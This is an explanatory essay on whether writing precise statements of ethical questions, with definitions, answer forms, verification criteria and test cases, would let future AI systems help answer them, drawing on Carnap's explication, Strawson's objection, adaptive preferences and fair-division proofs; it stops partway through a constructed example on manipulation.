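# Whether stating value questions precisely now will let AI help answer them later

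## The proposal to state value questions before AI works on them

A value question is a question about what is good, right, fair or worth caring about. Whether a city should spend its next million on schools or on hospitals is at least partly a value question, while how many people live there is a question of fact. Philosophers have argued over value questions for more than two thousand years. They draw distinctions, look for counterexamples and work out what a principle implies, but they mostly lack a way to confirm that an answer is right. For example, no measurement settles how much people alive today owe to people who do not yet exist.

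Today's leading AI systems are built on language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage, which lets them write answers, arguments and computer code on request. These systems do best when a person or a program can easily check their answers, and answers to ethical questions seem hard to check. Some researchers therefore propose that people state open ethical questions precisely now and specify in advance what would count as a correct answer. Later AI systems could then work on the questions, and others could check the work.

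### Why cheap checking matters

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the leading systems of February and March 2026 had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. The large exception was problems where progress is easy to verify and an agent can try many approaches using few resources. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's observation that AI agents were "exceptionally strong" on these problems.

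METR based this partly on public anecdotes and partly on MirrorCode, a benchmark it built with the research group Epoch AI, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a toolkit for biological data, about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take a human engineer without AI help between 2 and 17 weeks. The toolkit is public, so the original code may have been in the model's training data. But models also rebuilt several programs that passed a screen for memorisation, and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of having been memorised.

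Part of the explanation is that training depends on reliable feedback. Cooper and colleagues note that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), describes how checking also helps a model while it works on a software engineering ("SWE") job. The model writes tests for the program it has to produce, then repeatedly runs them and revises the program until the budget runs out. It makes plenty of mistakes, some of them silly, but the tests expose them and few are fatal. Greenblatt's impression is that models lose most of their advantage when they cannot run the check themselves, even if their trainers can.

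If that carries over to ethics, a criterion that an AI system could apply by itself thousands of times a day would help much more than a panel of philosophers who grade answers once a month.

It is less clear whether it does carry over. Greenblatt's strongest claims are about tasks that need few new ideas, and value questions probably need some. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis of METR's records of AI agents at work, tested several explanations of why agents are so much stronger at some tasks than at others. It found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributes mostly to the data and the method. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of current models' particular weaknesses. In that case, better models would close some of the gap even without exact wording.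 The premise is therefore well supported for software and a reasonable but less certain assumption elsewhere.

### From a list of questions to a precise statement

The questions are easy to find. In August 2019, Wei Dai collected a set of them in *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (Dai, 2019). Dai asks how to divide the benefits of advanced AI fairly, how an AI should combine the preferences of its different users, whether a universe that can hold far more computation matters far more, and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Dai mostly leaves open what would answer these questions. An editor who featured the post on its forum wrote that more detail on each point would probably improve it.

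An exchange in the comments shows why the missing detail matters. Dai had asked how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences. A reader found this odd, since the AIs would presumably do it however they wanted, unless Dai was asking how to program them. Dai replied that this was mostly the intended meaning, but that under some safety schemes an uncertain AI would ask its human operator, who would then need an answer too. The wording therefore covered at least two questions, and an answer that suits a programmer, such as an algorithm, may not help an operator who has an hour to decide.

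Dai has since stated the hope in terms closer to the present proposal. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai looks to future AI advisers as readers who might understand problems that people overlook. Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) uses "legible" for a problem that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand exists. A precise statement is also meant to let people recognise an answer.

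Such a statement has four parts. Dai's question about fairness can illustrate them: should the benefits of advanced AI be shared equally among all humans now alive, or go to each according to what they can afford to buy?

The question first needs defined terms. "Benefits" might mean money, access to AI services, or how well people's lives go, and equal shares of one can be very unequal shares of another. "Now" needs a date, and Dai also wonders about people at other times and places.

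The person asking the question also needs to say what form the answer should take. They might want a yes or no on the equal split, a ranking of several schemes, or a rule that takes a description of everyone's situation and returns a share for each person. They might also accept a proof that no rule can do everything they want. Two people who expect different forms of answer can argue at length even when they don't disagree.

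Next, authors set the verification criteria, the rules for when a proposed answer counts as correct or as progress. They have to do this before they know the answer, or they will be tempted to fit the rules to the answer they like. Here a criterion might be that two people in identical circumstances get identical shares, and that no other possible division would leave everyone better off. Conditions like these can serve as axioms, statements that an argument takes as given. A proof is a series of steps from axioms to a conclusion, in which every step follows by a fixed rule from what came before. Because the rules are fixed, a computer can check the steps using a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, which accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. This is about as easy as checking gets, but it doesn't establish whether anyone should believe the axioms.

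Last, a precise statement contains test cases, which are described situations with an agreed verdict. Suppose two people are alike except that one will die without an expensive medicine. Everyone involved agrees that when there is enough for both, a division that lets that person die is unfair. A rule that gives each person the same amount of money, too little to buy the medicine, gets the case wrong. Anyone defending the rule must then drop it, amend it or explain why the verdict was mistaken.

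### Whether missing definitions are the real obstacle

The fullest argument that philosophy is slow because it lacks precise definitions is Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay published by the research group AI Impacts. Ruthenis argues that philosophy lacks an operationalization, meaning a set of robust formal or semi-formal definitions that would let people tell successful philosophy from failed philosophy. Ruthenis considers this the main obstacle to both enlarging and automating the field. Physics, economics and psychology all have roots in philosophy, and once people had defined the subject matter of each, newcomers could specialise and funding followed. Philosophy could also be slow for other reasons, such as the difficulty of its questions or the small number of people paid to work on them.

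On this account, philosophical reasoning is the search for a few concepts that make a messy domain manageable. Ruthenis takes a formal version from the researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on stand for the details of some system, and H for a high-level description of it. H is a good description if, for every detail Lᵢ,

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other details) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

In other words, someone who knows H learns almost nothing more about Lᵢ from the other details. For a spinning gear, H might contain its speed and material, and a person who knows both learns very little about one fragment of the gear by inspecting another. In ethics, the details are people's moral reactions. Someone who hates stealing, killing and making others cry may arrive at a concept that covers all of these, such as not wanting to hurt people. Imagined cases help sort out the reactions. If theft still feels wrong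 when nobody could find out, fear of punishment cannot be the whole explanation.

If Ruthenis is right, most of the philosophy happens before anyone has an exact question, because finding H is hard and reasoning with it afterwards is comparatively routine. Writing a precise statement would then be a substantial part of the philosophy, and a badly chosen H would spoil whatever people or machines derived from it. Ruthenis also grants that the process starts with an "ought", because somebody has to decide which moral reactions to count. One example in the essay is leaving out violent criminals when working out which values a society wants to strive for. Choosing test cases also requires a value judgment.

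The essay is more ambitious than the proposal. Ruthenis wants a formal account of good philosophical reasoning in general, while the proposal takes one question at a time and can succeed with some questions even if it fails with others. Ruthenis also judged that language models could not form new concepts, which would leave people to frame the questions. AI's later record on mathematical problems makes that a risky assumption, and if models can also draft good statements, there would have to be another reason for people to do it now.

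### The chain of four claims

Put together, the proposal depends on four claims:

1. People can state a value question exactly without losing its point.
2. An exact statement makes proposed answers checkable.
3. Later AI systems will be able to answer the question.
4. People do better to write the statement now than to wait.

The later sections test these claims. The full proposal depends on all of them, so someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the chance that all of them hold at about 41 percent. The work could still be useful if a claim fails. For example, if AI systems never manage to answer the questions, human philosophers will still have more precise versions to work on. It would be worse if an early wording were wrong but stayed in use because later work depended on it.

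One reader of Dai's list denied that answers to such questions could be checked, writing that no argument for a particular ethical theory could ever be rigorous enough to show that the theory is correct. On this view, working on these questions would produce nothing. The best reply is that progress doesn't require showing that an ethical theory is correct. A proof that two attractive conditions conflict is progress, and so is a principle that handles a case on which its rivals failed. Even a person who thinks there are no moral truths could check both.

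Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect AI to speed up philosophical progress significantly, and compare its possible effect on the field to that of writing. The pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that philosophical answers generally can't be verified, but still puts the chance that AI could in principle get the big moral questions right at about 60 percent. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) finds similar hope in the logician Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, AI that can automate science should also be able to automate philosophy. The post's author nonetheless finds Dai's doubt more convincing. Dai points out that people understand how science works far better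 than how philosophy works, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to suit both.

The proposal partly avoids that doubt. A system given an exact question needs to reason well from definitions to an answer of the stated form, but it does not need a theory of what philosophy is. That kind of reasoning is closer to what AI already does well. However, the difficulty may only have moved from answering the question to writing it.

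### Two rivals

When a decision cannot wait, people will have to answer the value questions it raises now. But in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as painfully slow, with little chance that a person working alone will reach justified high confidence on many of its problems, even in a lifetime. People may be able to state a question precisely sooner than they can answer it. To do so, people who disagree about the answer must agree on what would count as one. The two tasks overlap, since agreeing on a test case already settles a small part of the answer.

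The opposite course is to leave everything to later systems, including the framing of the questions. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes an acquaintance who expects that the first advanced AI, if it does what its makers intend, will make it possible to copy human minds onto computers. The acquaintance would leave the philosophical questions to those copies. Bentham's Bulldog describes two less exotic routes. In the first, philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until the systems surpass them, and each generation of systems would then grade the next. This relies on people and machines being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The second, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, is to train many systems with different habits of reasoning, see which habits do best on questions that people can check, such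 as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then trust the systems with those habits on questions that people can't check.

Neither route requires anyone to state a value question exactly beforehand. Bentham's Bulldog admits that on both routes, good reasoning from bad starting points can lead to a consistent set of wrong beliefs, and that a system's success in mathematics may be weak evidence about its starting points in ethics. Precise statements with test cases would at least give people a way to examine such systems, so the proposal could help this rival approach as well as compete with it. This also matters for the dispute over timing, because *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that future AI help could make much of today's research on AI strategy far less valuable, but makes an exception for work that speeds up or improves that help.

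## What a question keeps and loses when it is made exact

The proposal's first claim is that people can state a value question exactly without losing its point. The example about sharing the benefits of AI tests this claim. One criterion there was that no other possible division would leave everyone better off, but "better off" could mean richer, healthier, more content or getting more of what one wants. Nobody can check a division against the criterion until somebody picks a meaning, and whoever picks one may answer a different question from the one first asked.

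### Carnap's four requirements

The best-known account of replacing a vague concept with a more exact one comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called this explication. He described it most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). People first clarify informally what they mean by the old concept, giving examples of uses they do and don't have in mind. They then construct a new concept with explicit rules for its use. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, point out that Carnap counted this clarification as part of formulating the problem, before any work on the answer. Test cases in a precise statement serve much the same purpose as this clarification.

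Carnap asked four things of the new concept:

- **Similarity.** People can use it in most cases where they used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences.
- **Exactness.** Explicit rules connect it to a system of other concepts. How exact it has to be depends on the task, as De Benedetto (2023) stresses.
- **Fruitfulness.** It helps people formulate many general statements, such as laws of nature or theorems of logic.
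- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

These requirements conflict. In Carnap's example, the everyday concept of a fish once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that leaves whales out, because they expected the new one to support many more general statements about animals. They gave up some similarity to get more fruitfulness, and most commentators think Carnap would always have done the same.

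Exactness also leaves things out. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace this through the early history of logic, where each stage let people reason more strictly but about fewer arguments. Debaters in Plato's Academy argued by analogy and example as well as by strict deduction. Aristotle then defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows by necessity, which excluded analogy and example. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises and sentences of four forms, such as "All A are B".

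The requirement of fruitfulness needs some repair for value questions. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, notes that Carnap's version fits many fields badly, and cites Joshua Shepherd and James Justus, who consider it inappropriate for normative concepts (concepts about what ought to be). Pinder would instead judge a new concept by the aims that led people to introduce it. If the aim is to decide whom to help, a definition of "better off" fails if it sends help to the wrong people, even if it yields hundreds of theorems. The proposal risks this kind of failure. Machines can check theorems with very little effort, so people who write statements for AI systems will be tempted to choose whichever definition yields the most theorems.

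### "Better off" as "has more of what they prefer"

One common way to make "better off" exact is to replace it with "has more of what they prefer". Written as a definition:

A person is better off with x than with y if and only if they prefer x to y.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) defends a version of this definition, which only compares situations. Baber's example is a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because her one alternative is homelessness, which she likes even less. By the definition she is better off married than on the street, although anyone would call her badly off. The definition therefore leaves out the everyday idea of simply being badly off. It also leaves out comparisons between people, because a ranking of one woman's options contains no information about whether her neighbour is doing better.

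In exchange, people can now derive things. Baber uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and persuades himself that they are sour. The fox ranks three outcomes, from best to worst:

1. grapes and no frustration
2. no grapes and no frustration
3. no grapes and frustration

A one-line definition and a ranking are enough to show that the fox gains by talking himself out of wanting the grapes, but would gain more by getting them. For people, this means that improving someone's life does more for them than teaching them to be content with it, if both take the same resources.

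A harder test is a person whose preferences have been shaped by deprivation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who hauled bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and were denied promotion. Nussbaum says Jayamma did not complain or spend time wishing for anything else. Most people would say a better job would make her better off, so her case looks like a good test.

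The definition doesn't settle whether a better job would make Jayamma better off, because "prefer" is still ambiguous. If it refers to felt desire, the kind that frustrates people when it goes unmet, the job would not make her better off, because she feels no such desire for it. A programme that removed people's wants would then do as much good as one that satisfied them, and a government should choose whichever was cheaper. But "prefer" could instead refer to informed preference, meaning what a person would choose after careful thought with all the relevant information. Baber thinks that Jayamma would readily take a better job but has concluded, correctly, that nobody will offer her one. On that reading, the job would make her better off.

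Informed preference gives the expected verdict here, but a small change to the case makes its verdict doubtful. Suppose a woman's upbringing has convinced her that women should not earn as much as men, and she turns down the better job despite knowing all the facts. The definition implies that she is better off hauling bricks. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and hers seems to be one of them.

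It is unclear how common such people are. Baber accepts that they exist but thinks many writers exaggerate their number. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns reviews some of the evidence in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts). Tania Burchardt studied a group of British people born in 1970 and found that, among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. David Clark found only limited support for the idea of adaptive preferences in research on poorer countries.

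The obvious fix is to exclude such preferences. Serene Khader's definition, which Robeyns quotes, covers preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we don't think they would have formed in good conditions. This would exclude the preference of the woman who refuses the job. But "basic flourishing" is itself a value term, and almost as vague as "better off". Excluding preferences can also go too far. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, warns that theorists who define such preferences as a lack of autonomy are especially likely to discount what deprived people think about their own lives.

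### Whether the exact version changes the subject

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson made the classic objection to explication in 1963. He wrote that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject", not to solve the philosophical problem. He compared explication to handing a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

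Pinder reconstructs the reasoning behind this remark. Everyday concepts serve several purposes at once, and philosophical puzzles arise when those purposes conflict. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, so perhaps the plate is really neither warm nor cold. The puzzle disappears if we talk instead about temperature as measured by a thermometer, because one of them may be wrong about the temperature. But we still haven't explained why both seemed right about the warmth.

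The same thing happens with "better off". People use the phrase to talk about what a person would choose, how her life feels to her, and whether she lacks things that everyone needs. Jayamma's case is puzzling because she seems well off by some of these standards and badly off by others. If we define "better off" as what she prefers, the only question left is whether she would choose the other job. Answering it doesn't settle the original worry that a contented woman might still be badly off.

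Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, which is built to cut them, and nobody says he is evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also thought that people who raise philosophical problems often wrongly believe they know how to use the words involved. His example, which Österblom (2025) discusses in *Broadening Explication*, was Zeno's paradoxes of motion. In one of them, a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on forever, so it seems that he can never arrive. Mathematicians answered this with the exact concept of a limit, which shows that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. The mistake was to assume that infinitely many distances must add up to an infinite one.

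Zeno's paradox supports Carnap because the exact concept solved the original problem and showed where people had gone wrong. Carnap's pocketknife analogy is a weaker argument. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends Carnap, points out that Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the everyday concept itself, whereas the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife.

This suggests asking, before making a value question exact, whether a more precise substitute would serve the asker's purpose. An aid agency choosing between raising wages and offering counselling needs a good way to rank the results and doesn't need an analysis of an English phrase, so explication suits it well. Explication is much less suited to a philosopher who wonders whether contented people can be badly off. This is only a rough guide, because Pinder leaves open whether ethical questions fit any of the kinds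 of philosophical problem he examines.

Pinder's more practical suggestion is to distinguish full explication, in which people stop using the old concept for the purpose at hand, from partial explication, in which they keep both. Strawson's charge applies mainly to full explication. People who keep both concepts can prove something about the exact one and then ask whether it also holds for the vague one. Maher gives three reasons to expect this to help:

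- The attempt to write an exact version often exposes an ambiguity in the original.
- If the two concepts agree in other cases, they will probably agree in the new one.
- People can translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces them.

Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, answer Maher with a dilemma. If the exact concept differs considerably from the vague one, a proof about the exact concept won't apply to the vague one. If they hardly differ, people could have argued in ordinary words from the start and kept the exact version in their private notes. They add that some vague questions have no answer. If a machine turned one person into two identical copies, they think nothing in our concept of a person would settle which copy was the original, so anyone who defined it exactly would be inventing an answer.

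The dilemma overlooks that a proof can be useful even when it fails to carry over to the vague concept, because the failure can show what that concept is not. In ordinary words, the argument from felt desire becomes "she has stopped hoping for more, so more would do her no good". Almost nobody would accept that, so we learn that being better off is not the same as having fewer unmet desires. Schroeder and Preston acknowledge that Strawson allowed for this use, since he thought an exact concept could serve as an object of comparison.

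Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering, the deliberate redesign of concepts, still disagree about the problem of changing the subject. Österblom reports that Herman Cappelen spent three chapters of a 2018 book on it, while Steffen Koch argued in 2023 that conceptual engineers should stop worrying about it.

### The paradox of adequate formalization

Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that the difficulty affects every attempt to formalize an informal concept. The formal version has to stay close enough to the concept to answer the original question, but differ from it enough to teach us something new, and the more it does of one, the less it does of the other. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization.

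We could define "better off" as "having a better life, all things considered", which is faithful to the ordinary meaning, but almost nothing follows from it. We could also define it as "having a higher income", which anyone with access to tax records could check, but then a woman with a good salary and a violent husband would count as better off than a poorer woman with a kind husband. "Having more of what they prefer" is somewhere between these extremes.

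A referee suggested to Dutilh Novaes and Reck that this is a trade-off and not really a paradox. They disagreed, because a formalization that gives up similarity altogether is no longer a formalization of the original idea. Either way, someone writing a precise statement has to decide how much similarity to give up and what to gain in return.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck still think that formalization is worthwhile, partly because of research on simple statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared such formulas with trained professionals. In a typical study, counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They also had school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors. In psychiatry, a simple rule for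 telling neurotic from psychotic patients is right in 70 percent of cases, compared with 55 to 67 percent for experts. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same result from the same information, while expert radiologists contradict themselves 20 percent of the time when they see the same chest X-ray on different days.

This is good evidence that a crude exact rule can beat a subtle judgement. But researchers could compare the predicted grades with the real ones and throw out any formula that did badly. Nobody will later observe whether Jayamma was "really" better off, so a bad formula for well-being could stay in use much longer. Consistency is a safer reason to use exact rules in ethics, since a fixed rule at least treats like cases alike.

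### Meeting the statement and capturing the question

When someone offers an answer to a precise statement of a question, people can check whether the answer meets the statement and whether the statement captures the original question. These checks are easy to confuse, but one can pass while the other fails. The logician Alfred Tarski made a similar distinction in his work on truth. He asked whether a definition was formally correct and, separately, whether it was "materially adequate", meaning that it fitted the idea people already had.

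Suppose Ana and Ben have ten units of some benefit to share. Ana grew up with very little. She wants two units and feels no desire for more. Ben always wants more. Economists often use a stricter form of the criterion about leaving everyone better off. They reject any division if another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose also that "better off" is defined by felt desire.

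The equal split now fails. If Ben takes three of Ana's five units, he is better off with eight, and Ana is no worse off because she still has the two she wants. Any other division that gives Ana more than two units also fails, because Ben could take the excess without making her worse off. So only divisions that give her two units or fewer can pass.

A proof assistant would correctly accept a formal version of this argument, because the conclusion follows from the definitions. But the software has no information about what people meant by "better off" beyond the definition they typed in. If we instead define "better off" by informed preference, and Ana would choose more if she knew what life with more was like, then every division that hands out all ten units passes, including the equal split and one that gives Ben everything. The software would also accept a proof of that result.

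Adding more rules won't close the gap, because comparing a vague concept with an exact one requires using the vague one, and the software contains only the exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, credits Howard Stein with a related point. To ask whether one exact concept suits a purpose better than another, people have to use a language other than that of the concepts they are comparing. Even in mathematics, where people agree much more about what they mean, a formal statement sometimes fails to capture the intended question.

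Test cases narrow the gap. We could add the verdict that Ana is better off with five units than with two, and a proof assistant would confirm that the felt-desire definition contradicts this verdict. People still have to choose the cases and agree on the verdicts, and sometimes they can't even agree on the facts. Nussbaum thought Jayamma seemed to lack any sense that the kiln was wronging her. Baber calls this highly speculative and thinks Jayamma had judged her chances accurately.

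Experiments can help too. Pinder describes how Jonah Schupbach tested a formula for how well a hypothesis explains some evidence. Participants watched someone draw balls from one of two urns, without knowing which, and after each draw they rated how well each urn would explain the results. On average, the formula came closer to their ratings than any rival measure. Researchers could test definitions of "better off" in the same way. But if they surveyed people like Ana, they would be assuming that her low expectations are evidence of what is good for her, which is in dispute.

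### Assumptions in vague questions

The strongest reply in defense of exactness is that people who ask vague questions make assumptions too, and theirs are harder to find. Someone who asks whether a policy leaves poor women "better off" has some meaning of the phrase in mind, and may switch to another halfway through an argument. Baber thinks this has happened in the debate about deprivation. Critics rejected preference as a measure of well-being because deprived people may want very little. In Baber's view, that objection applies to felt desire but not to informed preference. Readers can judge whether Baber is right only because someone has written down both definitions.

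Carnap's own work on confirmation is an even clearer case. Scientists often say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. Two assumptions about confirmation seem harmless, but together they imply that anything confirms anything. The first is that evidence confirms any theory that implies it, and the second is that evidence for a theory is also evidence for whatever follows from the theory. Let E be "it rained in Paris today" and H be "the Moon is made of cheese". The combined theory "E and H" implies E, so E confirms it. H follows from "E and H", so E also confirms H, and the same argument works for any other two statements. Carl Hempel published a result of this kind in 1945.

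The trouble is that "confirms" has two meanings, which are easy to separate once they are written in terms of probability:

- E makes H likely: P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9.
- E makes H likelier than it was: P(H | E) > P(H).

"Confirms" can mean "makes more likely" or "makes likely". Evidence that raises a hypothesis from 1 percent to 20 percent confirms it only in the first sense. The assumption about theories that imply the evidence holds in the first sense, apart from trivial exceptions, and the assumption about consequences holds in the second. Neither sense supports both assumptions, so the argument fails. Carnap himself confused the two senses in parts of his 1950 book, as he acknowledged in the preface to the second edition in 1962. Exact definitions had not prevented the mistake, but they made it possible to identify it precisely.

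The reply depends on critics reading the exact version and still being able to get it changed. That becomes harder if few people can follow the notation, or if others have already built on the definition. Authors can help critics by following Pinder's partial explication, which would mean publishing the original question beside the exact one, along with the meanings they rejected and the cases their definition gets wrong.

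## Which value questions can be given a checkable form

A value question usually contains several smaller questions whose answers need to be checked in different ways. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. For example, the question of which properties a voting rule should have is conceptual by this definition. The question of whether a particular list of properties is contradictory is not, because a proof can settle it.

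One example can raise both kinds of question. Under approval voting, people vote for as many candidates as they like. Suppose Alice likes A slightly more than B and hates C. Voting for both A and B would express her opinion best, but if she is sure that C will lose, she does better to vote for A alone, since her vote for B could only hurt A. Anyone can check that reasoning, but people can only argue about whether a good voting rule may reward such calculations. When four raters scored an objection of this kind, all gave it at least 0.96 out of 1 for correctness, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94.

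### Questions that a proof can settle

Proofs can show that principles conflict. Suppose Mia and Leo have to divide a bicycle, a violin and a telescope. Both value the bicycle at 2. Mia values the violin at 1 and the telescope at 0, and Leo values the violin at 0 and the telescope at 1. They want their division to meet two conditions:

- **Pareto optimality.** No other division would make one of them better off and neither worse off.
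- **Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX).** If one of them prefers the other's share, the preference disappears when we remove any single item from that share.

Pareto optimality requires that Mia gets the violin and Leo gets the telescope, since nobody else wants them. If Mia also gets the bicycle, Leo prefers her share, even after we remove the violin, which is worthless to him. If Leo gets the bicycle, Mia has the same complaint. So no division meets both conditions.

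The conflict here comes from items that one person doesn't want at all. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and Roughgarden that two people can always meet both conditions if each of them values every item at least a little. The paper also shows that relaxing EFX doesn't always help. In some cases, no Pareto optimal division gives everyone a share they value at even 70 percent of anyone else's after the removal.

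People can also prove what a principle implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) considers someone who defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and who thinks manipulation is always wrong. The entry concludes that this person must reject every form of influence except rational persuasion. That conclusion also requires the premise that coercion is always wrong, which anyone who accepts compulsory taxation will deny. A proof assistant would not accept the argument until someone added that premise.

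Proof can also settle whether something of a given kind exists. Researchers had asked whether an EFX division always exists if it need not be Pareto optimal. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives the first counterexample for people who never mind getting an extra item but may value items differently in combination, which shows that such people can't always find an EFX division.

Sometimes a rule exists but nobody can write it down. Suppose the future never ends, and we describe each possible future by an infinite list of how well off each generation is. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) discusses rankings of these lists that favour improvements in people's lives and treat generations equally, so that swapping two generations' positions makes no difference. Mathematicians have proved that rankings of this general kind exist, but their proofs use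 the axiom of choice, which lets them assume that an object exists without constructing it. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) reports that Lauwers showed in 2010 that such rankings are inherently non-constructive. An AI could therefore correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a fair ranking exists, but no AI could give a government an explicit one that covers every case. This is one reason to specify in advance whether a question asks if a ranking exists or asks for the ranking itself.

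### Questions that cases and data can partly settle

If someone defines a lie as a false statement, a single case refutes the definition, because a shop assistant who misremembers the opening hours says something false but doesn't lie. Test cases are good at refuting definitions but much worse at showing that a definition is right, since one that fits fifty cases may fail on the next. The check also depends on people agreeing about how to judge each case.

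Many moral arguments rely on facts that researchers can investigate. For example, the encyclopedia mentions some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate. Some people worry that a surgeon who exploits this effect manipulates the patient. If an experiment showed that the wording makes no difference, they would have much less to worry about, though an experiment can't settle whether exploiting such an effect is manipulation.

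People sometimes rely on a factual claim without noticing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an example in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Some people say that a program would not be conscious even if it passed the Turing test by convincing people in a typed conversation that it was human. But they defend this view with arguments that only work if no program could pass, such as that a program could never write love poetry.

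### Questions that only argument can address

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy* points out that a proof that two principles conflict shows that people must either reject an axiom or accept an unwelcome conclusion, but not which of these they should do. For example, Mia and Leo could satisfy EFX by giving Mia the bicycle and Leo the other two items, but Leo would then own a violin that he has no use for and that Mia would like. Somebody still has to decide whether avoiding envy is worth that waste.

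People can still judge the arguments. Cooper and colleagues think this is easier and less subjective than judging the conclusions, especially for someone who knows what others have already said. In the debate over the surgeon, for example, some people argue that she has to describe the risk somehow, so choosing the wording deliberately isn't manipulative. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival will be late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that clearly doesn't excuse him. Most people will accept that this example defeats the defence as stated, even if they think the surgeon does nothing wrong.

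Cooper and colleagues admit that their view is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, although both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. This is only modest support, because people can agree that an argument is important but disagree about whether it works.

A question may also have no answer. People disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and they have no agreed way to find out whether that question has an answer. Long disagreement is weak evidence either way, since we would expect it both if there were no answer and if the answer were very hard to find.

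### Why a proof can end a dispute

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai compares mathematics to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, however long it takes to find them. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. Similarly, a proof ends a mathematical dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. In philosophy, people can answer every argument with a counterargument, and Dai suggests that perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle all its problems.

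Dai also compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise its answer any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but someone watching never knows whether the current answer is the last one.

The comparison with NP is only an analogy, because problems in NP have well-defined correct answers and some value questions may not. But it describes well how a precise statement can separate the parts of a dispute that people can settle from the parts that may never be settled.

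Aaronson thinks most definite progress on old philosophical problems has come from replacing a riddle Q with a question Q′ that people could answer. He sets two tests for a good replacement. An answer to Q′ should be hard to ignore in later discussions of Q, and Q′ should be precise enough that people can see what progress on it would involve. Questions that a proof can settle are precise enough, but their answers may be easy to ignore. For example, people can easily ignore a proof that two principles conflict if nobody was tempted to accept both.

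### A constructed example: manipulation

The following precise statement is a constructed illustration. It starts from the question "When does influencing someone count as manipulation?" and borrows two characters from the encyclopedia, Irving and Tonya. The answer should be a rule that takes a description of how one person influenced another and returns "manipulation" or "not manipulation". Here is a candidate:

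A manipulates B if and only if A intentionally tries to get B to choose something by giving B a belief, emotion or focus of attention that A considers unwarranted.

This is a version of the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls that view the most influential account, though he rejects it. The test cases are:

| Case | Agreed verdict | Result under the definition |
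|---|---|---|
| Irving tells Tonya that a flat is noisy, knowing that it is quiet, so that she won't rent it. | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| He shows her accurate noise measurements for the flat. | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
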